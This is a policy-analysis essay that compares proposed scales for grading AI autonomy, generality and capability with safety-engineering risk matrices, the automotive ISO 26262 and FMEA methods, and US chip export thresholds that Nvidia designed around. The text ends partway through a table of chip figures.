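*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind, grades AI performance against skilled adults. Level 1, "Emerging", is roughly the level of an unskilled person. Levels 2, 3 and 4 require the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a level 5 system outperforms everyone. Narrow and general systems are graded separately, and AlphaGo, for example, is a level 4 narrow system. A general system reaches a level by meeting its standard on most tasks. This works like a lenient minimum, because a system can do badly on a few tasks but can't make up for weakness in many fields by excelling in others.

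Morris and colleagues leave autonomy out of this grid. VentureBeat's *Here is how far we are to achieving AGI according to DeepMind* explains that they put it in a separate table, with levels from 0, where a person does everything, to 5, where the AI is fully autonomous, and set out the risks for different levels. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that evaluators should measure autonomy and capability separately, because autonomy is a design decision that a developer can make independently of how capable the model is. An autonomy score therefore applies to a particular product, not to the model inside it.

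More recent work concentrates on ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the DeepMind levels and proposes a list of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. It argues that existing tests don't cover all of human cognition or compare machines with people reliably enough.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that Morris and colleagues treat generality as a choice between "narrow" and "general". They grade it from G.0 to G.5 instead, where G.1 is mastery of a single task and G.5 covers everything people can do with their minds. They grade three other properties in the same way:

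- **Autonomy** runs from complete dependence on a person (A.0) to no oversight at all (A.5).
- **Efficacy** is the power to change the surroundings, from none (E.0) to comprehensive control in the physical world (E.5).
- **Goal complexity** runs from no goal (GC.0) to the ability to set open-ended goals (GC.5).

Intelligence has no scale of its own, though goal complexity covers part of it.

The efficacy level comes from a table with two inputs, how much the system can change and what kind of environment it works in. The table is equivalent to a sum in which small, intermediate and comprehensive impact get 1, 2 and 3 points, simulated, human-mediated and physical environments get 1, 2 and 3 points, and the level is the total minus one. A system that can only observe gets 0 in any environment. One input can therefore compensate for the other unless the system can't act at all. A regulator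 could combine the three properties similarly, by taking their mean but setting the score to zero if any property is absent.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, however, give each system a profile across the four properties and do not calculate a total. The last two columns below are not theirs, and show what would result from combining the levels.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Sum | Minimum |
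|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 13 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 14 | 2 |

The sum ranks the self-driving car first, and the minimum ranks the language model with tools first. This is the same disagreement as between N and P, but with real products. Which order is right depends on whether the worry is a crash or a system that escapes control.

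Their profiles lead to a different kind of graded rule, in which each property has its own duties. More autonomy means closer supervision, from periodic review at A.1 to continuous monitoring with a way to override the system at A.4. More efficacy means stricter safety measures. More complex goals call for better methods of checking that the system is pursuing the right ones, and generality helps determine whether rules for a single industry are enough. This kind of rule needs no formula for weighing autonomy against intelligence. A ban cannot work this way because it must either prohibit a system or allow it.

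Hendrycks and colleagues instead add everything up. They divide human cognition into ten abilities, including reasoning, mathematics, working memory and visual processing, and test an AI on each with tasks adapted from human psychological tests. Each ability is worth 10% of the total, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5, OpenAI's model of August 2025, scores 57%. The score combines generality and intelligence but leaves out autonomy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points to a related gap: the definition does not make clear whether an AI that performs well only when prompted would count as AGI.

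A sum like this can hide a serious weakness. Both models scored 0% on storing new long-term memories. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that cannot retain new information between sessions can be generally intelligent, whatever its other scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept the point, writing that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, and recommend publishing all ten results along with the total.

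Fourati recalculated the totals with stricter formulas, starting from GPT-5's 58%, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* also reported when the definition came out.

| Formula | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over p from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

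Depending on the formula, GPT-5 is either more than halfway to AGI or far from it. The 16% also depends partly on an arbitrary choice in the method. A geometric mean with a zero in it is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. With one thousandth instead, GPT-5's score would roughly double. Averaging over a range of exponents avoids having to pick one, but it does not remove this problem. For the four invented systems, the average is about 0.84 for Q, 0.70 for P, 0.60 for W and 0.56 for N, so Q still ranks ahead of P.

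A mean of 100% is possible only if all ten abilities are at 100%, so this scheme's threshold for AGI is already a conjunctive cutoff. The choice of formula matters only for systems below that threshold.

Chojecki combines the two designs by pairing a continuous score with a ladder of levels. To reach a level, a system has to meet several numerical minimums at once. In one set of these, the requirement for autonomy rises from 0.6 to 0.75, 0.9 and 1, while the requirement for generality rises from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.9 and 1. A system's overall level is the lowest level it reaches on any property, so the ladder is a minimum that moves in whole steps. It makes a ban less abrupt but keeps the assumption that a high value on one property can't make up for a low value on another. A system with full generality still goes no higher than its autonomy allows.

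*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, grades autonomy alone. It defines five levels by what the model controls in a program. At the lowest level, the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. At the next four, the model chooses between paths, chooses which tools to use and how, decides whether to continue, and finally writes and runs new code. The paper considers 14 values, such as privacy, safety and accuracy, and marks nine as more at risk when autonomy rises. For the other five, including efficiency and equity, greater autonomy brings both benefits and risks.

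The argument about security suggests a jump at the top of this scale. Up to the fourth level, developers control which code the agent can use and can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can cause breaches nobody planned for. But this jump involves only one property. A clumsy coding assistant that runs whatever it writes would be fully autonomous in this sense but nowhere near the triple intersection. In one of the paper's historical examples, American warning computers falsely reported in 1980 that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and the error came to light only because people checked one warning system against another. Those computers were neither general nor intelligent, so a rule that followed the minimum would have ranked them as harmless, even though the false report could have been dangerous if people hadn't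 checked it.

The most detailed formula comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. Version 0.8 of AIVSS, its scoring system for AI agents, came out on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). The system rates a security flaw in an agent, not the agent as a whole. It starts from the flaw's severity on CVSS, the software industry's usual scale from 0 to 10, and increases it according to ten features of the agent, none of which measures intelligence. The features include autonomy, access to tools, long-term memory, cooperation with other agents and the ability to modify itself. Each feature scores 0, 0.5 or 1. For autonomy, an agent gets 0 if a person approves every action, 0.5 if it acts alone only where little is at stake, and 1 if it acts alone in critical systems.

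The calculation has two steps:

increase = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of the ten features / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + increase) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 by default and 0.5 if no one has shown how to exploit it. The mitigation factor runs from 1 for weak safeguards to 0.67 for strong ones. With the default values, a flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0 scores 8.2 (high on OWASP's scale) in a passive reporting tool whose features add up to 1, and 9.4 (critical) in an agent whose features add up to 7. Strong safeguards would lower the agent's score to 6.3 (medium).

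The formula averages the ten features, so an agent with full autonomy and no tools gets the same increase as one with every tool and no autonomy. It combines the flaw's severity with the agent's features like an "or", so a severe flaw scores high in any system, and any flaw scores high in a highly agentic system. If all ten features are at 1, attackers are already active, and safeguards are weak, even the most trivial flaw scores 10. This is the reverse of the ban's logic, but it suits OWASP's purpose because an attacker needs only one way in.

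### Have any of these schemes been checked against harm?

Nobody appears to have tested any of these schemes against a record of actual harm. Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies, news articles and research, and sorted them by value. These statements can show which risks people foresee, but not how often harm happens at each level. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe their efficacy levels as heuristics that apply in advance. OWASP's experts ranked the main security risks by judgement, and the project calls its lowest mitigation factor provisional until organisations report how well safeguards work in practice.

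Hendrycks and colleagues measure ability and do not claim that their score predicts even economic effects. Fourati does compare his average with outside results. His average for GPT-5 is 24%, which is closer than Hendrycks and colleagues' 58% to the 10% and 18% that two versions of the model achieved on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles. His average for GPT-4 is 7%, close to the 6% it achieved on another hard test. This evidence is thin, because it covers only two models and uses a different test for each, and it also concerns ability rather than effects.

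The closest thing to a count of real problems is the number of published warnings about security flaws in agent software. According to VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance*, that number seems to depend on how widely people use a product and how active its community is, as well as how autonomous it is. A warning doesn't show that anyone was harmed, and popular software attracts more people who look for flaws. But the pattern suggests that a score built from a system's properties would miss the effect of how many copies are in use.

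Only systems that are strong on some properties and weak on others could provide evidence for choosing between the formulas. An accident involving an agent that is strong on all three would help little, because every formula rates that agent as dangerous. Serious harm from systems like Q, where a person nominally approved each step, would be evidence against using the minimum, and so would a long record of harm from narrow systems like N. If systems like Q and N were widely used for years and people never lost control of one, the case for banning only systems with all three properties would be much stronger.

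## What has safety engineering learned from scoring combinations of factors?

For decades, safety engineers have combined two or three ratings into a single risk level, and critics have documented the faults of this practice in detail. Many of these faults come from the arithmetic of combining ratings, so they could affect a rule about AI as easily as one about car brakes.

### Risk matrices

The most common scoring tool is the risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. In an example from JPT, an oil-industry magazine, engineers estimate a 40% chance of severe losses while drilling one section of a well, which would cost $1 million to $5 million. They find the matching cell in the grid and use its colour, usually green, yellow or red, as the problem's priority.

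Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined how well the colours in a risk matrix agree with a numerical measure of risk, such as likelihood multiplied by severity. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (e.g. less than 10%). Hazards of the same colour are rated equal even if one is far larger, and hazards of different colours can be ranked in the wrong order because the ranges of risk in neighbouring cells overlap.

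Cox then worked out what a matrix needs if people are to trust it at least at its extremes. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post that goes through his proofs, explains two of his conditions:

- **Weak consistency.** Every hazard in a red cell has a higher numerical risk than every hazard in a green cell.
- **Betweenness.** If likelihood and severity both rise gradually, a hazard cannot go from green to red without passing through a cell of another colour.

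Weak consistency means that a red cell can never share an edge with a green one. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 in three equal classes, and the middle row has a green cell for medium severity next to a red cell for high severity. A hazard with severity 0.65 and likelihood 0.65 is green with a risk of 0.42, while a hazard with severity 0.68 and likelihood 0.35 is red with a risk of 0.24. The same thing happens at any shared edge. A line joining hazards of equal risk slopes downwards, since higher severity offsets lower likelihood, but the edges of cells are vertical or horizontal. The line therefore crosses the edge, leaving part of the green cell above it and part of the red cell below it.

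For a similar reason, a red cell cannot lie in the bottom row or the left column, where likelihood or severity can be close to zero. A matrix with red and green cells therefore needs at least a third colour. Betweenness rules out all 2 × 2 matrices, because a hazard can cross from the bottom left cell to the top right through the point where the four cells meet. Cox's third condition is that hazards with equal risk should share a colour, at least among the greens and reds. Only one three-colour 3 × 3 matrix meets all three conditions.

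| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High likelihood** | green | yellow | red |
| **Medium likelihood** | green | yellow | yellow |
| **Low likelihood** | green | green | green |

The bottom row of the risk matrix is green even for the most severe harms, because it covers likelihoods starting at zero. An unlikely catastrophe therefore gets the same colour as a trivial mishap, which is a serious drawback for anyone worried about rare disasters.

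Cox's harshest result is that a risk matrix can do worse than a coin toss when hazards become less likely as they become more severe. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains this with a 2 × 2 matrix and hazards for which likelihood = z − severity. If z = 0.75 and "high" begins at 0.5 on both scales, a hazard with severity 0.4 and likelihood 0.35 is low on both, so it is green, with a risk (severity × likelihood) of 0.14. A hazard with severity 0.6 and likelihood 0.15 is high on one, so it is yellow, with a risk of 0.09. Every green hazard on this line has a risk of at least 0.125 and every yellow one at most 0.125, so the matrix ranks all these pairs the wrong way round, while a coin toss would get half of them right.

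Vatanpour and colleagues searched real data on 12 infections that patients can catch from transfused blood for the problem Cox described. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), but the matrix separated low from medium risks correctly. Its low category combined risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. They found a pair in the wrong order only after generating extra hazards from a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that Cox's concern is valid but had limited practical effect in this case.

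### Objections, defences and a repair

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems, which arise at every stage from choosing the factors to acting on the result. Many come from ordinal scales, whose numbers give an order but no distances, like finishing places in a race. Multiplying such numbers has no clear meaning, but engineers routinely multiply a severity of 2 by a likelihood of 3. A tiny change near the border between two classes can also move a hazard from one to the other. If the class falls from 2 to 1 and the method multiplies the factors, the score halves.

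Krisper repeats an example that Cox based on an American military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. The standard would arguably rate the small spills a medium risk and the large one a high risk, but the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week. Krisper would replace such risk classes with numerical ranges and probability distributions. But a numerical method also fails if its designers leave out an important factor, and they may still get no feedback until an accident years later.

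Defenders of risk matrices mostly make modest claims. Julian Talbot (2018), who uses them in workshops, says they give some consistency and draw attention to the largest risks. He values the discussion they start, sometimes more than the rating itself. Vatanpour and colleagues would also keep matrices, as long as the results only inform decisions. That defence is of little use to a legislator, because under a statute the category a system falls into determines the outcome.

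Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, tried to repair the matrix for weather warnings at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology. They describe a plausible but flawed design that sorts rainfall into separate classes for moderate, severe and extreme, and issues a warning when any class has at least a 10% chance. Consider a forecast of 9% for each class, and another of 11% for moderate rain and zero for the rest. The first leads to no warning and the second to a yellow one, even though the chance of at least moderate rain is 27% in the first and only 11% in the second.

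They solve this by nesting the classes. For Sydney, the classes are more than 100 mm of rain in a day, more than 150 mm and more than 200 mm, so a day with more than 200 mm counts in all three. The forecaster estimates the chance of each, and the highest warning level among the three applies. The warning therefore never falls when heavy rain becomes more likely or more severe. Taggart and Wilke also provide a way to score forecasters against the rain that fell. This scoring may be the hardest part to copy for AI, because rain gauges produce results every day and nobody has a comparable record of people losing control of AI systems.

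### Three factors in car safety

The closest precedent for a three-property rule is ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. According to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, engineers rate each hazard on three factors:

- **Severity** runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries.
- **Exposure** is the probability of being in a situation where the failure would matter, from E0 to E4.
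- **Controllability** runs from C0, where people can generally avoid the harm, to C3, where they can hardly do so or not at all.

The standard uses a table to convert the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. Higher levels require a more demanding development process. Combinations that fall below A are rated QM, for quality management, and need only ordinary quality control. Krisper points out that engineers can get the same answer by adding the class numbers. The 36 combinations in which every rating is at least 1 divide as follows.

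| Sum of the three classes | Level | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D | 1 |
| 9 | ASIL C | 3 |
| 8 | ASIL B | 6 |
| 7 | ASIL A | 8 |
| 6 or less | QM | 18 |

The highest possible sum is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so only a hazard with the top rating on all three factors gets ASIL D. Lowering any one rating by a class lowers the level by one step, down to QM. In Electronic Design's example, a hazard rated S3, E3 and C2 adds up to 8 and gets ASIL B, which fits the rule. The sum does not work for ratings of zero, because a hazard that can't hurt anyone needs no ASIL, however often it occurs.

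ASIL D is therefore a cutoff that applies only when all its conditions are met, but it is also the top level of a graded scale. A hazard that narrowly misses D is still rated ASIL C, although Krisper says that dropping from D to C halves the development effort. By contrast, an AI system that narrowly misses a triple-intersection ban faces no restrictions under the ban.

The car standard also treats uneven ratings differently from the ban. A hazard rated S3, E4 and C1 has the top rating on two factors and a low one on the third, and it gets ASIL B. A hazard rated S2, E3 and C2 is one class below the top on all three, and it gets the lower ASIL A. The second hazard would rank higher under a rule based only on the factor furthest from its top rating.

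Adding ratings is less arbitrary here than in most scoring systems. Electronic Design explains that each step in exposure or controllability represents about a tenfold change in probability. For at least these two factors, adding steps is therefore equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Adding ratings in an AI score would mean little without a similar link to probability, and nobody has shown that a step in autonomy multiplies any probability by a fixed amount.

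Engineers still have to make debatable choices about the ratings. Krisper notes that a situation gets an exposure rating of E2 if most drivers meet it a few times a year and E3 if an average driver meets it once a month or more, which leaves it unclear where six times a year belongs. Engineers can rate exposure by how often a situation occurs or by how long it lasts, and the choice can change the class.

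Van Eikema Hommes (2016), in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, a study for the American road safety regulator, shows how much can depend on these choices. A driver leaves a motorway on a sharply curved ramp with adaptive cruise control switched on, and the system, whose radar has a limited view, fails to slow down for the car ahead. The crash would rate S3 for severity and E2 for exposure, because the situation is fairly rare, and the standard's examples suggest C0 or C1 for controllability. The result is QM, so a potentially fatal hazard needs no special safety measures. The final level could be higher, because the standard uses the worst driving situation for each hazard. But Van Eikema Hommes found no clear evidence for the low controllability rating, and recommends relying on severity alone when there are no valid statistics. The aviation software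 standard, DO-178C, already relies on severity alone.

Autonomy affects ratings under these standards too, because controllability depends on people's ability to react. Removing the driver pushes controllability towards its worst rating. Electronic Design concludes that every safety-related component in a driverless car would therefore need ASIL D, but this goes too far. Under the addition rule, a severe hazard in a rare situation (S3, E2, C3) would need only ASIL B.

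The American military standard MIL-STD-882E rates software by the severity of potential mishaps and by a category that includes the software's degree of autonomy. Van Eikema Hommes warns that partly autonomous software isn't necessarily safer than fully autonomous software, since aircraft crews have got into danger when they were confused about what the automation was doing. A regulator who gives an AI system a lower autonomy rating because a person approves its main steps could likewise underestimate its risk.

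### Why carmakers stopped relying on multiplication

Car manufacturers and their suppliers also use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team lists the ways a part or process could fail and decides which to fix first. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) describes the traditional method, in which the team rates each failure from 1 to 10 on severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000.

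This number treats the three factors as interchangeable. Barsalou compares a failure that threatens lives but is easy to detect, rated 10, 6 and 2, with one that customers would barely notice but is very hard to detect, rated 2, 6 and 10. Both get 120. Quality Digest (2020) also objects that the method multiplies ordinal numbers.

AIAG (2008), which publishes the American car industry's manual on failure mode and effects analysis, was already advising companies not to use the risk priority number as their main measure of risk. In 2019 it issued a joint handbook with the German industry association, VDA, that replaced the number with a rating called Action Priority (AIAG, 2019). According to VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), one reason for the joint handbook was that suppliers to both markets had to rate failures with two different sets of tables, which caused confusion.

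Action Priority comes from a lookup table. Gray (2019), in *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*, explains that the table covers all 1,000 combinations of ratings and gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. He illustrates the flaw in the old method with the score 80, which 21 combinations produce. The old method could not distinguish between them, although they include a very severe failure (10, 8, 1) and a trivial one (1, 8, 10).

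Each failure gets a priority of high, medium or low, and the two failures that scored 120 now get high and low. For a high priority, the team must either improve the product or process or justify in writing why its existing measures are enough. It should do the same for a medium priority, and it may leave a low one alone. The handbook presents these as priorities for action, not as measurements of risk, which the old number seemed to be.

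The new method does not necessarily require more work. Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of ratings and compared the table with an old rule that required action at a risk priority number of 100 or more. With the table, teams would take the same number of actions if they acted on high and medium priorities, and fewer if they acted only on high ones. SAE International (2021) introduced Action Priority in its own FMEA standard, but Barsalou notes that companies can still use the risk priority number instead.

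A lookup table can express judgements that multiplication cannot, such as the view that a deadly failure is important however easy it is to detect. But the people who write the table have to defend its entries, since no formula produces them.

### The ban and the tiers as risk matrices

Cox and the car engineers wrote about physical hazards, so applying their results to autonomy, generality and intelligence is an argument by analogy. In this analogy, the danger of an AI system corresponds to the numerical risk, and the three properties correspond to the factors.

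If each property is either strong or not strong, the eight possible combinations form a 2 × 2 × 2 block of cells. Under the triple-intersection ban, one cell is red and the other seven are green. The red cell shares a side with each of the three green cells for systems with exactly two strong properties. Cox's argument therefore applies unless danger depends only on the weakest property, in which case lines of equal danger follow the sides of the cells instead of cutting through them.

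Count-based tiers satisfy weak consistency. Every system in RT-3 is stronger on all three properties than every system in RT-0, so any score that rises with each property will rank them in the right order. But the tiers fail betweenness, because the cell where every property is weak touches the cell where every property is strong at one corner, as in Cox's 2 × 2 matrix. One small upgrade can therefore take a system like W, which is just below "strong" on every property, from RT-0 to RT-3.

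Under ISO 26262, a small change cannot move a hazard from the lowest level, QM, to the highest, D. It can raise each of the three factors by at most one class, which adds at most 3 points to the sum, and the highest QM hazard is 4 points below D. The hazard could still jump to C, which is a large change. An AI scheme could also prevent jumps from bottom to top by giving each property 0 points if it is weak, 1 if moderate and 2 if strong. If the lowest tier covered totals up to 2 and the highest only a total of 6, no small upgrade could move a system from one to the other. With moderate ratings on all three properties, W would score 3 and already have some duties before the upgrade.

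The tiers also have the poor resolution that Cox found in matrices. Whatever the formula for danger, the count is sure to rank two systems correctly only if one is in RT-0 and the other in RT-3. If systems were spread evenly over all possible ratings, fewer than 2% of random pairs would qualify. If the three properties always rose together, 42% would, so the tiers' resolution depends heavily on Aguirre's claim that pushing one property tends to raise the others. A ban might weaken that link. Vatanpour and colleagues expect negative correlations to be common because safety work makes the most severe hazards rarer, and a ban on the triple intersection would similarly remove systems that are strong on everything and leave the uneven ones.

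The car standard, the FMEA methods and the risk matrix all include severity, the amount of harm a failure would do. The AI proposals use autonomy, generality and intelligence, which describe what a system is like and how well it performs but don't measure how bad the result would be. This difference may matter more than the choice of formula. The new FMEA table gives severity the most weight, which is impossible under a rule that leaves severity out.

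### Tiers based on expected harm

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines AI risk tiers as categories of expected harm that specify in advance which safeguards apply to a system at each level. A system's tier depends on how likely it is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, including harm by people who misuse it. The paper presents the results of a discussion that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, held with experts from government, industry, academia and civil society.

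A risk matrix can show which combinations of severity and likelihood are acceptable. For instance, assessors might accept a minor harm at a likelihood of 85% but reject it at 95%, and accept a serious harm at 1% but reject it at 5%. Cox criticised this format, although each category here is supposed to correspond to a numerical range, which removes some of the ambiguity. Society, not the companies, should decide how much risk to accept.

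Numbers are not available for every danger, so Caputo and colleagues propose different methods for different kinds. Cybersecurity suits numerical estimates best, because it has established methods and incident reports, and small attacks will probably come before large ones. Where estimates would be too uncertain, assessors should write representative scenarios. The full scenario would mark the highest tier, and partial versions of the harm would mark lower ones. If scenarios don't work either, the tier should depend on what the system can do.

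Loss of control, the danger behind the triple-intersection ban, is one of the harms they find difficult to estimate, because the possible outcomes vary so widely. Their numerical method is therefore least useful for the risk that most concerns Aguirre, and a regulator may have to judge systems by their capabilities instead. They are also cautious about capability tests, which can miss dangers in systems with uneven abilities and show only the minimum a system can do. When statistics are missing, aviation judges by severity alone, which would be stricter. Losing control of a very capable system might be catastrophic in the worst case, so this approach could put such a system in the top tier even if that outcome seemed unlikely.

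Caputo and colleagues also want safety buffers, so that a borderline system is not placed in too low a tier. The buffers would be larger where measurements are less certain and at higher tiers, where mistakes are more serious. An AI ban with such buffers would treat a system as strong on a property even if its measured rating was somewhat below the threshold.

Each system would be classified repeatedly. Before training, a developer would forecast its abilities from the planned computation, data and design, and adopt the first safeguards, such as protection against theft of the model's weights. Tests during and after training would then confirm or change the tier. A released system could also move up because somebody found a new way to get round its safeguards or a skilled group of attackers appeared. In either case, the three properties, and therefore the number of strong ones, might not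 have changed.

Safeguards can lower a system's risk tier. Under a risk budget, the developer chooses the cheapest measures that reduce the risk enough. A regulator could instead require specific measures at each tier, which gives developers less freedom but might work better while the science is immature or if the regulator does not trust companies to weigh cost against risk. Neither approach works if attackers can remove the safeguards, which Caputo and colleagues say was possible in 2025. An extremely capable system might then belong in the unacceptable tier whatever protections its developer had added.

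## Do cutoffs lead designers to build just below them?

Developers decide how autonomous, general and capable to make a system. If a law imposes costs on systems above a cutoff, a developer whose planned system would fall just above it has a reason to redesign the system to fall just below. Economists call a sudden jump in cost or obligation at a threshold a notch, and they call a crowd of products or firms on the cheaper side bunching.

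### What a developer gains by stopping short

Suppose a company plans an agent rated 0.9 on autonomy, generality and intelligence, and a law imposes a burden on any system that reaches 0.7 on all three. Lowering a rating makes the product less valuable. The first small cut costs little, because the company gives up the least useful features first, but each further cut costs more. A simple formula with this shape is

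loss = c × d²

where d is the size of the cut in tenths of a point and c, in millions of dollars, depends on the property. Let c be 4 for autonomy, 12 for generality and 20 for intelligence. The numbers are invented, but the order is plausible because customers pay mainly for what a system can do. To get under the line, the company has to cut a rating by slightly more than two tenths.

| What the company lowers to just under 0.7 | Loss |
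|---|---|
| Autonomy | $16 million |
| Generality | $48 million |
| Intelligence | $80 million |
| All three | $144 million |

If complying with the law would cost $30 million, the company lowers only its autonomy rating, which loses it $16 million and saves it $14 million overall. In general, a developer gains by avoiding an "and" rule whenever the smallest of its three possible losses is less than the cost of complying. Under an "or" rule with the same thresholds, the company would have to lower all three ratings to avoid the law, at a cost of $144 million, so it would pay the $30 million instead.

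Suppose many companies plan such agents, each with a different preferred level of autonomy. Any company that would have chosen a level between 0.70 and about 0.97 does better just under 0.7, because moving down from 0.97 loses 4 × 2.7², or about $30 million, which is roughly the burden of staying above the line. Companies therefore avoid that range and cluster just below it. A heavier burden widens the gap. Under an outright ban, a company above the line loses the entire value of its product. If that value is $100 million, even a company that wanted an autonomy of 1 would rather lose $36 million by building below the line.

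Bunching does not necessarily mean the law has failed. Aguirre wants developers to build tools instead of autonomous general systems, so a company that permanently gives up autonomy has done what he wants. The law fails if the property it gave up contributed little to the danger, or if someone can easily restore it afterwards.

A smooth burden gives every company a reason to lower its score, but it doesn't make companies crowd at 0.7. Suppose a company pays $4 million for each tenth of a point of autonomy, with no threshold. Cutting autonomy by d tenths saves $4d million and costs $4d² million, so the best cut is half a tenth wherever the company starts. Companies that would have chosen 0.9, 0.72 and 0.6 choose 0.85, 0.67 and 0.55. If the law charges the same rate for all three properties, most of the cutting again falls on autonomy (0.05, against about 0.017 for generality and 0.01 for intelligence).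 A smooth burden also rewards every company, including those far from any line, for lowering a measured rating without lowering the danger.

Count-based tiers contain several notches. The largest is probably between RT-2 and RT-3, because the formal proof that the Future of Life Institute requires at RT-3 amounts to a ban.

### Chips for the Chinese market

The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The first version of the limits, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, set a conjunctive cutoff on two properties. The new controls covered a chip only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more and had a processing performance of at least 4,800. Performance here means trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number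 of bits in each operation, so 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second are enough, as are 300 trillion 16-bit ones. The rule listed four ways of reaching 4,800, to suit different kinds of chip, but the transfer rate applied to all of them.

Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, lowered the transfer rate. Its A800, a substitute for the A100, exchanged data at 400 GB/s instead of 600, according to a November 2022 Reuters report in The Express Tribune. Nvidia's A800 datasheet also gives 400 GB/s. The H800 followed in March 2023, according to TechRadar's *A look at the unbelievable Nvidia GPU*. It was a modified H100, Nvidia's most powerful AI chip at the time, with about half the transfer rate, according to an industry source cited in Fudzilla's *Nvidia modifies H100 to sell it to China*.

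An "and" rule can miss a chip that is far over one limit. The H800 kept the H100's performance of nearly 16,000, more than three times the limit, but Nvidia could sell it freely because its transfer rate was under the limit and the rule covered only chips that reached both. Dividing each rating by its limit gives the H800 about 3.3 for performance and less than 1 for transfer rate. The average of the two is about 2, well above the 1 that a chip exactly at both limits would score.

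The lost transfer rate mattered less than regulators assumed. TechRadar reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that DeepSeek's success partly reflects failures in how the United States had implemented its earlier controls. Those failures are only part of the explanation, since other companies could buy the same chips.

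The government was slow to react. Gregory Allen, who studies AI policy at CSIS, told a congressional committee that, according to former officials, the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022, but the Commerce Department didn't change the limits until October 2023. In the year between the two rules, Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion. That figure covers more than the two modified chips, whose exact sales are not public, but it suggests that leaving the market would have cost Nvidia more than redesigning its chips.

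#### The 2023 rule

In October 2023 the department dropped the transfer rate. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the new rule restricts chips that exceed "either of two parameters", the old performance limit or a new limit on performance density, which is performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without a density limit, a buyer could get the same power by combining many individually legal small chips. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that officials probably wanted to lower the performance limit to 1,600, but that this alone would have covered discontinued chips and gaming chips. Density separates newer, more efficient designs from older ones.

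The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also created a notification band below the main limits, with thresholds for chips that companies design or market for data centres.

| Performance and density | Export to China |
|---|---|
| performance of 4,800 or more; or 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more | licence, which officials normally refuse |
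| performance of 2,400 to 4,800 with a density of 1.6 to 5.92; or 1,600 or more with a density of 3.2 to 5.92 | notification; the government decides within 25 days whether the chip needs a licence |
| anything else | free of these controls |

Gaming chips never need an ordinary licence under this rule, but exporters must notify the government of those with a performance of 4,800 or more.

The new rule is closer to an "or", but it still has corners. A chip with a density of 6 needs a licence at a performance of 1,600 but not even a notification at 1,599. The same jump occurs at 4,800 for chips with a density below 1.6. In Cox's terms this is a fault, because a red cell (licence) touches a green one (no notification).

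Nvidia designed a new set of chips for China. One of them, the H20, runs 296 trillion operations a second, according to TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025). If these are 8-bit operations, its performance is 2,368. The table compares this with approximate figures for three other chips, based on Nvidia's published speeds and the size of the chips.

| Chip | Performance | Density | Limit it falls just under |
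|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | performance of 2,400 |
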